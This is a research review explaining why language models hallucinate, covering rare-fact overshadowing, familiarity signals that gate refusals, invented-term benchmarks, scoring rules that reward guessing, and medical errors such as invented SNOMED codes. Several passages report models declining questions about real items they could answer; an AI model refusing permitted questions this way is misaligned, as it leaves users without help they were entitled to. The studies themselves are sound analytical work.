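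The formulas, fitted to random tokens, also predicted hallucination rates for models trained on natural-language tasks. Their average relative error was 8 per cent, or about 4 points if the true rate were 50 per cent. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond random tokens, but the tasks still used invented facts and known ratios, whereas it is hard to count all the ways ordinary text expresses a fact and its competitors.

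The effect of model size is less clear. Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models overshadow rare facts more because they generalise more readily. Yet in their 2024 tests on random tokens, the average rate rose only from 77.3 per cent for the smallest Pythia model to 82.1 per cent for the largest, which had about 18 times as many parameters.

The stage of training may matter more. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested Pythia models as they learned from random tokens. Overshadowing often rose to nearly 100 per cent early in training and eventually fell to zero. Larger models peaked sooner but also recovered faster. The researchers suggest that common examples account for most of the errors at first, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned those, rare examples make up more of the remaining errors and influence training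 more.

These models are trained on the same small dataset many times. But a model trained on the Internet may see a rare fact only once or twice, so it might never see the fact often enough to recover.

### Strong signals that are wrong

Overshadowing differs from ignorance because the model has a strong signal that is wrong for the case. A fact that isn't rare can still be overshadowed by a more common one.

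Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tried to separate these two kinds of error in Llama-3-8B. They blocked the flow of information from a subject's name to later words and measured how much the model's output changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and as unassociated otherwise. An example of an associated hallucination is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned with him. An unassociated one might name a random city for someone the model knows nothing about.

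Associated hallucinations made up 1,406 of the 8,787 errors, or 16 per cent. The table compares the two kinds using AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Llama-3-8B | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, using the answer's probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, using the best internal probe | 0.69 | 0.93 |
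| Errors refused after training on the same kind | 33% | 82% |
| Share of all answers, least popular subjects | 1% | 94% |
| Share of all answers, most popular subjects | 14% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations were much harder to detect. This is partly to be expected, because they are defined as the errors that most resemble correct answers in how the model uses the name. The poor result from using the answer's probability to detect them is still informative, because the researchers did not use that probability to classify the errors.

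The last two rows show that the mix of errors changes with popularity. Associated hallucinations made up about 1 per cent of errors on the least popular subjects and 29 per cent on the most popular. There were more errors overall on rare subjects, but the detectors would be more likely to miss an error about a popular one.

A model can also encode the correct fact and still follow the wrong signal. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions whose answers the models had encoded, and found that 9 to 43 per cent came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

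Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found similar failures in newer models. They wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. They asked the models, which could not search the web, to pick the matching scientist, and separately asked them about the relevant facts.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices where the model knew both facts |
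|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 53.0% |

These two models made almost no errors when the prompt included both scientists' profiles. They could evidently compare the scientists, but they did not reliably use facts learned in training without the profiles.

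The same researchers tested models on everyday exceptions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Short distances usually suggest walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 such questions, error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers designed the questions as traps, so these figures don't indicate how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

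The results also do not establish that training frequency caused the errors. At every setting, models chose wrongly less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong 8.2 per cent of the time in those cases and 13.5 per cent in the others. Hu and colleagues suspect that links to particular awards, institutions or fields misled the models, but they could not count those links in the companies' private training text.

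## Why do models answer when they do not know?

Language models have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and these signals affect whether an assistant answers or declines. Yet many models describe diseases, battles and festivals that researchers have made up. One reason is that a name can be familiar even if the model never learned the fact the user asks for. Another is that most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know".

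### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals in Google's Gemma 2 models that show whether the model knows a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to compare athletes, films, cities and songs that the model knew with ones it did not. Some features were active mainly for known names of all four kinds, and others mainly for unknown names. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the assistant version of the model decline questions about names it knew, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about names it did not know. The features came from the base model, so later training seems to have used a distinction that was already there.

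Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features associated with being unable to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

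The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model had apparently not learned which papers he wrote. This explanation is plausible, but it covers only one error and does not show how common such errors are. The method relies on a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers said it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

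Half-familiar names are a particular problem because the signal reflects whether the model recognizes the name, not whether it knows the fact the user wants. Ferrando and colleagues excluded names that fell between their definitions of known and unknown, so their experiment provides less evidence about such names.

Models can also rate how familiar a name is, but some do it far better than others. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 names of bacteria. Half were wholly invented, such as "Solispira lumina", and half combined a real word with an invented one, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum". They asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the species was not real. The share of invented species that a model rated as known ranged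 from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 92 per cent for a small Llama model.

GPT-5-nano's result may partly reflect general caution, since it also answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models did. For real species, the ratings were informative but not decisive. Across models and traits, average accuracy was 72.6 per cent for species rated "limited" and 79.7 per cent for those rated "extensive". (These figures give equal weight to each possible value of a trait, so a model can't score well just by always choosing the commonest one.)

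### Sixty thousand things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a much larger test, with 62,411 invented terms and names. The researchers made terms by splicing real words together and swapping the results into real phrases, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made names of events and works by attaching distinctive words to common patterns, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched 3.4 billion documents and discarded every candidate they found.

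Something missing from those documents may still exist. A web search flagged 4.6 per cent of a sample as real, but removing those items barely changed the results. A harder problem is that some invented terms have an obvious meaning. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list, but levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so it is not absurd for a model to explain the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug. The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if the model expressed doubt, asked for context or made a hedged guess from the parts of the phrase, and as a hallucination otherwise. The rates below are therefore shares of all questions, and they include replies that simply confirm that the thing exists.

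Six widely used open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered questions about the whole collection. They wrongly accepted an invented item in 16.2 per cent of replies when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant. Averaging the published results gives 22 per cent for questions about when it originated or happened and 29 per cent for questions about where. Models that can recognise an invention when asked directly often fail to object when the user assumes it exists.

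The researchers tested other models on smaller samples, bringing the total to 23 models. The table shows hallucination rates for some of them on 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
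| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. It accepted fewer inventions when asked for a date than when asked whether they existed, so a presumption of existence can't be the only influence. Jung and Gonen suggest that it is harder to produce a plausible answer to questions with a narrow range of possible answers, such as dates, than to open questions about meaning or use. But this doesn't explain why GPT-OSS supplied dates as readily as meanings.

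The models that declined most often on invented items, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more often on common real ones. When the researchers read 64 replies that counted as abstentions, they found false or invented claims about related matters in 11 of them.

Models accepted an invented term more often when it was a more probable string of words or more closely resembled the real term it came from. This fits the idea that partial familiarity triggers an answer, but the correlations were only about 0.2, so most of the variation between terms had other causes.

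### Size, reasoning and medical training

Larger models were not consistently better at recognising when something was made up. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates for invented events and works fell as the models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 32 billion.

| Question | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 13.6% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
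| What does it refer to? | 31.0% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| When? | 32.1% | 20.5% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 33.4% |
| Where? | 33.3% | 24.8% | 18.6% | 16.1% | 43.1% |

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters also did worse than one with 8 billion on most questions, though the two came from different releases. According to OpenAI, size might not help because a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A larger model also recognises more words, so more invented terms may be partly familiar to it, but Jung and Gonen did not test this explanation.

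The reasoning models in their study rarely confirmed that an invented item existed, yet they often supplied its meaning, date or place. More reasoning seemed to help one of them, GPT-OSS. On questions about where an invented term came from, it hallucinated in 72.7 per cent of replies at its low reasoning setting and 43.9 per cent at medium. However, at medium it ran out of tokens on about three quarters of these questions, and the researchers counted only the finished replies. The questions it finished may have been the easiest to dismiss. On questions about whether a term existed, where it finished 98 per cent of the time, the rate fell only from 4.1 to 2.4 per cent.

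Jung and Gonen tested whether medical training helps a model recognise a fake medical term. They compared two medical models with general models from the same families, using 1,102 invented terms based on lists of diseases, drugs and other medical vocabulary. The table shows average hallucination rates over the four kinds of question.

| General model | Rate | Medical model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
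| Gemma 3 4B | 90.1% | MedGemma 4B | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.8% | BioMistral 7B | 76.0% |

Medical training accompanied a large improvement in one pair of models and worse results in the other, so knowing medical vocabulary evidently doesn't guarantee caution about it. Two pairs are too few to show which part of the training made the difference. The researchers also didn't test the medical models on real terms, so MedGemma may have become better at recognizing invented terms or just more likely to refuse. It still accepted nearly half of the invented terms.

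The full results also suggest that fake medical terms are most dangerous when they combine words that are common in training data. When asked what an invented disease such as "hemophilia lymphoma" meant, the six open models explained it as though it were real 47 per cent of the time on average. They did so 22 per cent of the time for a smaller set that included coined words with few familiar parts, such as "Airsicol" and "Convulorrhea". The two sets may also differ in other ways. Patients are probably more likely to garble a diagnosis into real words than into a wholly new one.

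### Invented items and obscure real ones

If unfamiliarity prompts a model to refuse, it should refuse most readily when asked about a name unlike any it has seen. The greatest risk of hallucination may then come from real things it has seen only occasionally. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence for this in a side experiment to its larger test of long conversations.

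The study used 350 short questions in five fields. For art and research, it used the same templates to ask about obscure real items and invented ones. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a painting by Abir Karmakar shown at a small gallery, and another asked which gallery represented a nonexistent work called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". The real research papers had fewer than 50 citations. In both fields, models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones.

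Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real item leaves some traces in the training text, which puts the model in a "dangerous middle zone" where it has enough information to make a guess worthwhile but not enough to get the answer right. This agrees with Anthropic's Karpathy example, but the experiment did not examine the models' internal signals or count how often the items appeared in training text. The questions also asked for details such as a painting's exact size or a paper's identification number, and a model might have learned a good deal about a painting without learning its dimensions.

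Jung and Gonen reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that invented items can stand in for rare ones. They compared invented items with rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in their document collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of eight models, two kinds of item and four kinds of question, the abstention rate for invented items had a correlation of 0.777 with the rate for rare items and 0.306 with the rate for common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare items, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typing error.

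A correlation measures whether two rates rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose four models decline 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of questions about invented items, and 60, 50, 40 and 30 per cent of questions about rare real ones. The correlation is 1, yet every model declines 30 percentage points less often when the item is real. Fan and colleagues' result could therefore hold for every model in Jung and Gonen's study without lowering the correlation.

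The two studies also differed in their models, measures of rarity and questions. Jung and Gonen's comparison mostly used small open models, while Fan and colleagues' experiment included GPT-5.2. One study defined rarity by counting exact matches in a known collection. The other used citations and local exhibitions as a proxy, though a paper with six citations may still appear on dozens of websites. Asking "Does it exist?" suggests that the answer may be no, while asking for a paper's identification number does not.

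Tests with invented terms are therefore useful for comparing how readily models answer, but they don't measure how often a model will be wrong about a rare disease, because an answer about a real disease may be correct, while any straightforward answer about an invented one is a hallucination. If Fan and colleagues are right, a model that reliably rejects invented diseases may still guess about obscure real ones.

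The experiment also adds to the mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes models abstain more. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more, especially on obscure real items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

### Why guessing pays

Internal signals of familiarity are useful only if the model acts on them, and Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests instead reward models for guessing when they are unsure. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

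The researchers reviewed ten influential tests, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user, which might include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. A model could therefore score lower for admitting it does not know than for giving an answer that contains errors.

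A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues call this threshold t. It is 50 per cent with a penalty of 1, 75 per cent with a penalty of 3, and 90 per cent with a penalty of 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. Giving no points for wrong answers and t points for abstentions creates the same incentive.

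Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. The researchers add to it by telling the model the penalty along with the question, which they call an open rubric. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and a model can't be expected to find the correct balance if it isn't given the stakes.

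The mathematics shows how a model can maximise its score, but not how strongly test scores have shaped existing models. Developers can train a model to abstain even if this reduces its accuracy somewhat, and several have. The argument more convincingly explains why methods that reduce hallucination can look unattractive, and the researchers tested this explanation directly.

### Telling models the penalty

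Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each model with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores per question, with the score without the safeguard before the arrow and the score with it after.

| Scoring rule | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
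|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, rule not stated | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Penalty of 1, rule not stated | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| No penalty, rule stated | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Penalty of 1, rule stated | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The top row shows accuracy as it is usually reported. By that measure, the safeguard lowered every model's score even though it reduced the number of wrong answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved every score, including the one without a penalty. The improvement without a penalty is partly a result of the design, because when abstaining earned nothing, the researchers used a different safeguard that chose the better of the two answers.

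Simply stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's ordinary score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose, but they still overestimated how often they were right and answered too many questions. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

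Stating the rule also changed how two smaller OpenAI models compared. When prompts did not mention scoring (the first two columns of results), GPT-5-mini again declined to answer far more often than o4-mini. The last two columns show results from prompts that told the models to make their best guess.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
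| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 61.7 per cent of the questions and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and that of wrong answers by 55.9. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, which suggests that its original refusals were mostly sensible.

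Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A patient asking about a drug dose, for example, will not specify a penalty for a wrong answer. Tests with stated penalties can show whether a model can adjust its caution, but in ordinary use the model must also judge how serious a mistake would be.

### Current results on hard questions

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues launched a benchmark in November 2025 that covers 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. It adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, and final scores range from −100 to 100. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best scored only slightly above zero.

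Models have improved greatly since then. In the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. Scores on public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models have memorised the published questions.

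These two figures also show what Fable does when it can't produce the right answer. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the wrong answers make up

79 − 67 = 12 per cent of all questions

The best-scoring model on the test fails to give a fully correct answer to 21 per cent of questions (100 − 79). It answers about 57 per cent of these wrongly (12/21), and abstains or gives a partly correct answer on the rest. Because the published scores are rounded, the true share of wrong answers could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 per cent, which is still more than half.

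Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has a rate of 4 per cent by the same measure. It gives a wrong answer to at most 4 per cent of all questions, compared with Fable's 12 per cent. But its net score is below the leaders', which implies it answers no more than about 66 per cent of questions correctly. Users might prefer Fable if they can easily check answers and Carbon if they can't. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8 per cent, but it is a very small model that presumably has much less knowledge and mostly declines to answer.

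Carbon's result shows that a capable model can recognise most of its own knowledge gaps on difficult questions. It does not rule out that rare facts still cause hallucinations, because Artificial Analysis selects questions by difficulty and does not measure how often the relevant facts occur in training text. A question may be hard because the fact is rare, because two similar facts are easy to confuse, or because a common association suggests the wrong answer.

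## Do rare medical terms and rare diseases cause more hallucination?

Language models diagnose extremely rare diseases much less accurately than less rare ones, and at least one model relies more on clues in a drug's name when the drug is rare in its training text. However, models have invented code numbers even for routine blood tests. Whether rarity explains a medical error depends on what is rare: the disease, its name or the particular fact the model needs.

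### An early link between rarity and wrong answers

Language models may be especially prone to hallucination in medicine because many medical terms and diseases are uncommon in general text. *Decoding Rarity* (2025), a review of rare-disease diagnosis, gives scarce training examples as a reason to expect more errors, but adds that few researchers had systematically tested models on rare diseases.

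In *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to link errors to rare terms. They put questions from five medical collections to five models, two of which had extra medical training, and examined 250 of the answers. Some answers contradicted the facts, such as one claiming that Noonan syndrome is not inherited. Others were irrelevant, such as one that gave advice on vitamin C and smoking in response to a question about heart surgery in people over 80. A third group stayed on topic but didn't answer the question. The researchers counted only the first two kinds as hallucinations, although an irrelevant answer may be true. On one collection, human raters found that 8 to 9 per cent of the sentences from two of the models contradicted the references or had no support in them.

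Ji and colleagues measured rarity by taking 100 answers from the general models and looking up the main terms in each question, usually disease names, in Google's counts of words in books from 1950 to 2019. The terms were rarer on average when the answer was problematic. They concluded only that low frequency may cause hallucination and that proving it would take more work.

That caution was justified, because the sample was small and word counts in books are a poor substitute for counts in training text. Questions with rare terms may also be harder for reasons other than the rarity of the terms. One collection took its questions from the titles of research articles, such as whether the carbon dioxide that extremely small newborns breathe out matches the level in their blood. Many people could not answer that question even if they knew every word in it.

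Some errors clearly had a cause other than rarity. When the researchers asked who can get eczema, Robin-medical, a medically trained model, produced a list of multiple-choice options and picked one. Eczema is a common disease, so the model had probably learned the format of exam questions too well.

*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) also attributes errors about medical facts to rare terms. Models were least accurate on signs and symptoms (41 per cent) and hormones (55 per cent). The failures included "swallow syncope" (fainting while swallowing) and the little-known steroid fluprednisolone. But they also included asterixis, a flapping tremor of the hands. That term is rare in everyday writing but well covered in medical text, where textbooks describe it as a sign of liver failure.

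### Extremely rare and less rare diseases

A more direct test compares diseases by how common they are. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, drew 2,000 patients from 10,374 real cases. Each record listed findings such as seizures or short stature, and the confirmed diagnosis. The researchers gave the findings to language models and asked for the five most likely diseases. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one person in 100,000. The table shows how often the first suggestion was correct.

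| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Llama scored 4.6 per cent on the ultra-rare cases, the best result among eight small open models. DeepSeek did much better, but reasoning helped it less than the table suggests. With reasoning switched on, it returned no answer for 90 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and those 90 tended to be harder. On the cases it answered in both settings, reasoning raised its score by only 1.9 percentage points.

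The size of the gap depends on how accuracy is averaged. Most of the small models were roughly 9 to 25 times as accurate on the less rare diseases as on the rarer ones when every patient counted equally, but only about two to six times as accurate when every disease counted equally. A few diseases with many recorded patients can dominate an average over patients. All the diseases in this study are rare, so it does not compare rare diseases with common ones such as asthma.

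Ultra-rare diseases might simply be harder to diagnose from a list of findings. The profile-matching program provides some evidence against this, because it did nearly as well on ultra-rare diseases as on the others. But some of its profiles came from the same publications as the patient records. With a stricter control for this overlap, its accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell to 5.2 per cent, about the level of the best small language models, so its results may not show that the cases were solvable.

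The number of patients with a disease is also only a proxy for how often the disease appears in training data. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, the gap hardly changed. They had too few such pairs to rule out training frequency as a cause, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to frequency.

A wrong first suggestion isn't necessarily a hallucination, since a doctor who asks for five possibilities expects most of them to be wrong. It becomes more like one when the model presents the suggestion with unjustified confidence, and the models were badly overconfident about ultra-rare diseases. Better confidence estimates could not fully solve this problem for the small models. If a model is right in a fraction p of cases and answers a fraction c of them, then

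accuracy on the answered cases ≤ min(1, p/c)

Llama would get 46 of 1,000 ultra-rare cases right. If it answered only 100 of the 1,000, at most 46 per cent of its answers could be correct, even if it always knew which cases to choose. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, it could answer no more than 51. DeepSeek would get more than 200 right, so it could answer 100 cases reliably if it knew which ones to choose.

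Case collections may also make diagnosis look easier than it is in a hospital, because researchers record the findings after they know the diagnosis. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) identified rare diseases directly from hospital notes and found that models diagnosed them poorly, despite better results in earlier work.

Some of these failures may happen because the model doesn't suggest the right disease, even though it would recognise it if given the name. Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, trained a smaller model on simulated conversations about more than 575 rare diseases and used it to suggest candidate diagnoses to a large model. This improved the large model's top-five accuracy (how often the right disease was among its first five suggestions) by over 17 per cent. The result resembles the finding that models recall facts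 more easily when choosing from a list, but the smaller model may also have supplied knowledge the large one lacked.

### Guessing what a drug does from its name

A model can often guess an unfamiliar drug's class from the standard ending of its name, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models rely on these endings for 653 real drugs. One of the models they tested was OLMo 3, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each drug name appeared in it.

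The researchers asked the model to choose a drug's definition from several options, then replaced the beginning of the name, the ending or both with nonsense. Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for the invented "dimicillin" and 0.2 for the wholly meaningless "dimiglimto". The ending then accounts for

(0.7 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 71 per cent

of the difference that the real name makes. The rest comes from the beginning of the name or from the combination of the two parts. If the combination matters most, the model probably knows something about that particular drug.

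*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from Ai2, which develops OLMo, concludes that OLMo 3 has less knowledge of drugs than its answers suggest. The model relied mainly on the ending of the name for 120 of the drugs (18 per cent) and on the whole name for 115. For 384 drugs (59 per cent), the real name made little reliable difference compared with a nonsense name. In a second task, which asked about using a drug for a particular condition, the model relied mainly on the ending for 12 per cent of drugs, and the real name made little difference for 51 per cent.

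OLMo 3 usually chose the right definition when it relied on the ending of a drug's name. It was right for 87 per cent of these drugs, compared with 88 per cent where it relied on the whole name and 24 per cent where the name made little difference. The ending is less useful for details that differ between drugs in the same class. OLMo 3 described antazoline, an antihistamine, as though it worked like naphazoline, a decongestant. Readers could also seldom tell from its explanations how it had chosen. For 70 drugs where it relied on the ending, it chose the right definition 56 times but mentioned the ending in only three of those explanations.

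In the definition task, the model tended to rely more on a drug name's ending the rarer the drug was in the training text, with a rank correlation of −0.21. The second task showed no significant link (−0.06), although the model still relied more on the whole name for common drugs. Both correlations are weak, but they exclude the drugs whose names made little difference, more than half of the total. If those were also the rarest drugs, the true effect of training frequency could be considerably larger.

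Invented drugs caused similar confusion. Mo and colleagues read 70 replies in which models treated a fictitious drug as real, and in 55 of them traced at least some of the claims to real drugs. The models often attached true information to the wrong name, which is hard for a patient to notice because the details sound familiar.

### Brand names and generic names

Replacing a drug's generic name with its brand name changes how common the term is without changing the drug. Generic names are more common than brand names in large public collections of training text. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic names with brand names in 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, two collections of medical exam questions. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 6.9 points for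 Llama 3 70B, from 76.6 to 69.7 per cent.

The models could usually match a drug's brand name to its generic name, and the larger ones did so with over 97 per cent accuracy in a separate multiple-choice test. They may have learned facts about a drug mostly from sentences that used its generic name, and failed to apply those facts when a question used the brand name.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect instead that the models had memorised exam questions. In one large collection of training text, they found overlapping text for 99 per cent of the MedQA test questions, compared with 34 per cent for MedMCQA. However, if the new names had disrupted memorised questions, we would expect accuracy to fall more on MedQA, and it fell more on MedMCQA.

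The experiment also lacks a comparison in which the replacement name is as common as the original. White and Arase's grammar tests included such a control, and most of the drop in accuracy occurred even when the replacement words were common. Some of the 4-point drop here may likewise come from unfamiliar wording in general. Swapping brand names for generic ones would have helped test this, but the two exams had only 29 places to do so.

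### Invented codes for routine blood tests

The strongest evidence against a simple link between rarity and hallucination comes from medical coding. SNOMED CT is a standard vocabulary that gives each medical concept a numeric code so that hospitals record it consistently. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three models to assign these codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. The dataset had 272 summaries, 68 of them in the test set. The researchers counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the current US edition of SNOMED CT.

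The table gives results for three of the settings. In the first, the researchers gave the model the phrases to code. In the second, the model had to find the phrases itself. In the third, the model found the phrases, a search program retrieved five possible codes for each, and the model chose one.

| Nonexistent codes | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied, share of all codes | 14.3% | 13.6% | 19.3% |
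| Phrases supplied, share of distinct codes | 38.2% | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Model finds phrases, share of all codes | 13.6% | 10.9% | 17.8% |
| Model finds phrases, share of distinct codes | 28.3% | 24.9% | 34.5% |
| With retrieval, share of all codes | 0% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Invented codes make up a larger share of distinct codes than of all codes written because the models repeated real codes more often, on average. A code that a model writes 100 times counts 100 times among all codes but only once among distinct codes. A few invented codes came up frequently, but most appeared only a few times each.

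Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes, and each Claude model produced only one. Its effect on coding accuracy is less clear. For Opus, one measure of overlap with the reference codes rose from 9.0 to 14.6 per cent, but the F1 score, which penalises both missed and incorrect codes, fell from 61.2 to 22.6 per cent.

Codes that exist can also be wrong. When the researchers supplied the phrases, 45.3 per cent of Opus's answers matched the reference code and 13.6 per cent were nonexistent codes. The remaining 41.1 per cent were real codes that did not match the reference, although some may have been acceptable alternatives.

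Born and colleagues tested whether rare concepts caused more hallucinations by counting how often each concept occurred in another 100,000 discharge summaries. These counts had a correlation of only −0.04 with the share of invented codes when the phrases were supplied. The frequency of the phrase itself had no significant effect. Many of the phrases with the most invented codes were abbreviations from standard blood tests, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell.

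### Why the correlation may be so weak

The researchers counted concepts in hospital notes, which are mostly private, rather than in training text. They also counted each concept without its code. MCV may appear thousands of times in a model's training text, but its SNOMED number may almost never appear. As in Kandpal and colleagues' study, the relevant count would be the number of training documents that contain both items, here the concept and its code.

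These codes are also arbitrary facts, like birthdays, so the theory of singletons would predict that models invent codes even for a very common blood test if few documents state its code. The weak correlation is good evidence that models hallucinate about common concepts too, but it gives little reason to think that rare facts are no more prone to hallucination.

The errors suggest that models may have partly learned some of the codes. Each code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits. When Opus found the phrases itself, 24.9 per cent of its distinct codes did not exist and 24.8 per cent broke the vocabulary's formatting rules, nearly always because of the check digit. About one in ten random numbers would pass this check by chance, while a real code with a single wrong digit would always fail. Partly learned codes are therefore one possible explanation, though the researchers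 did not test it.

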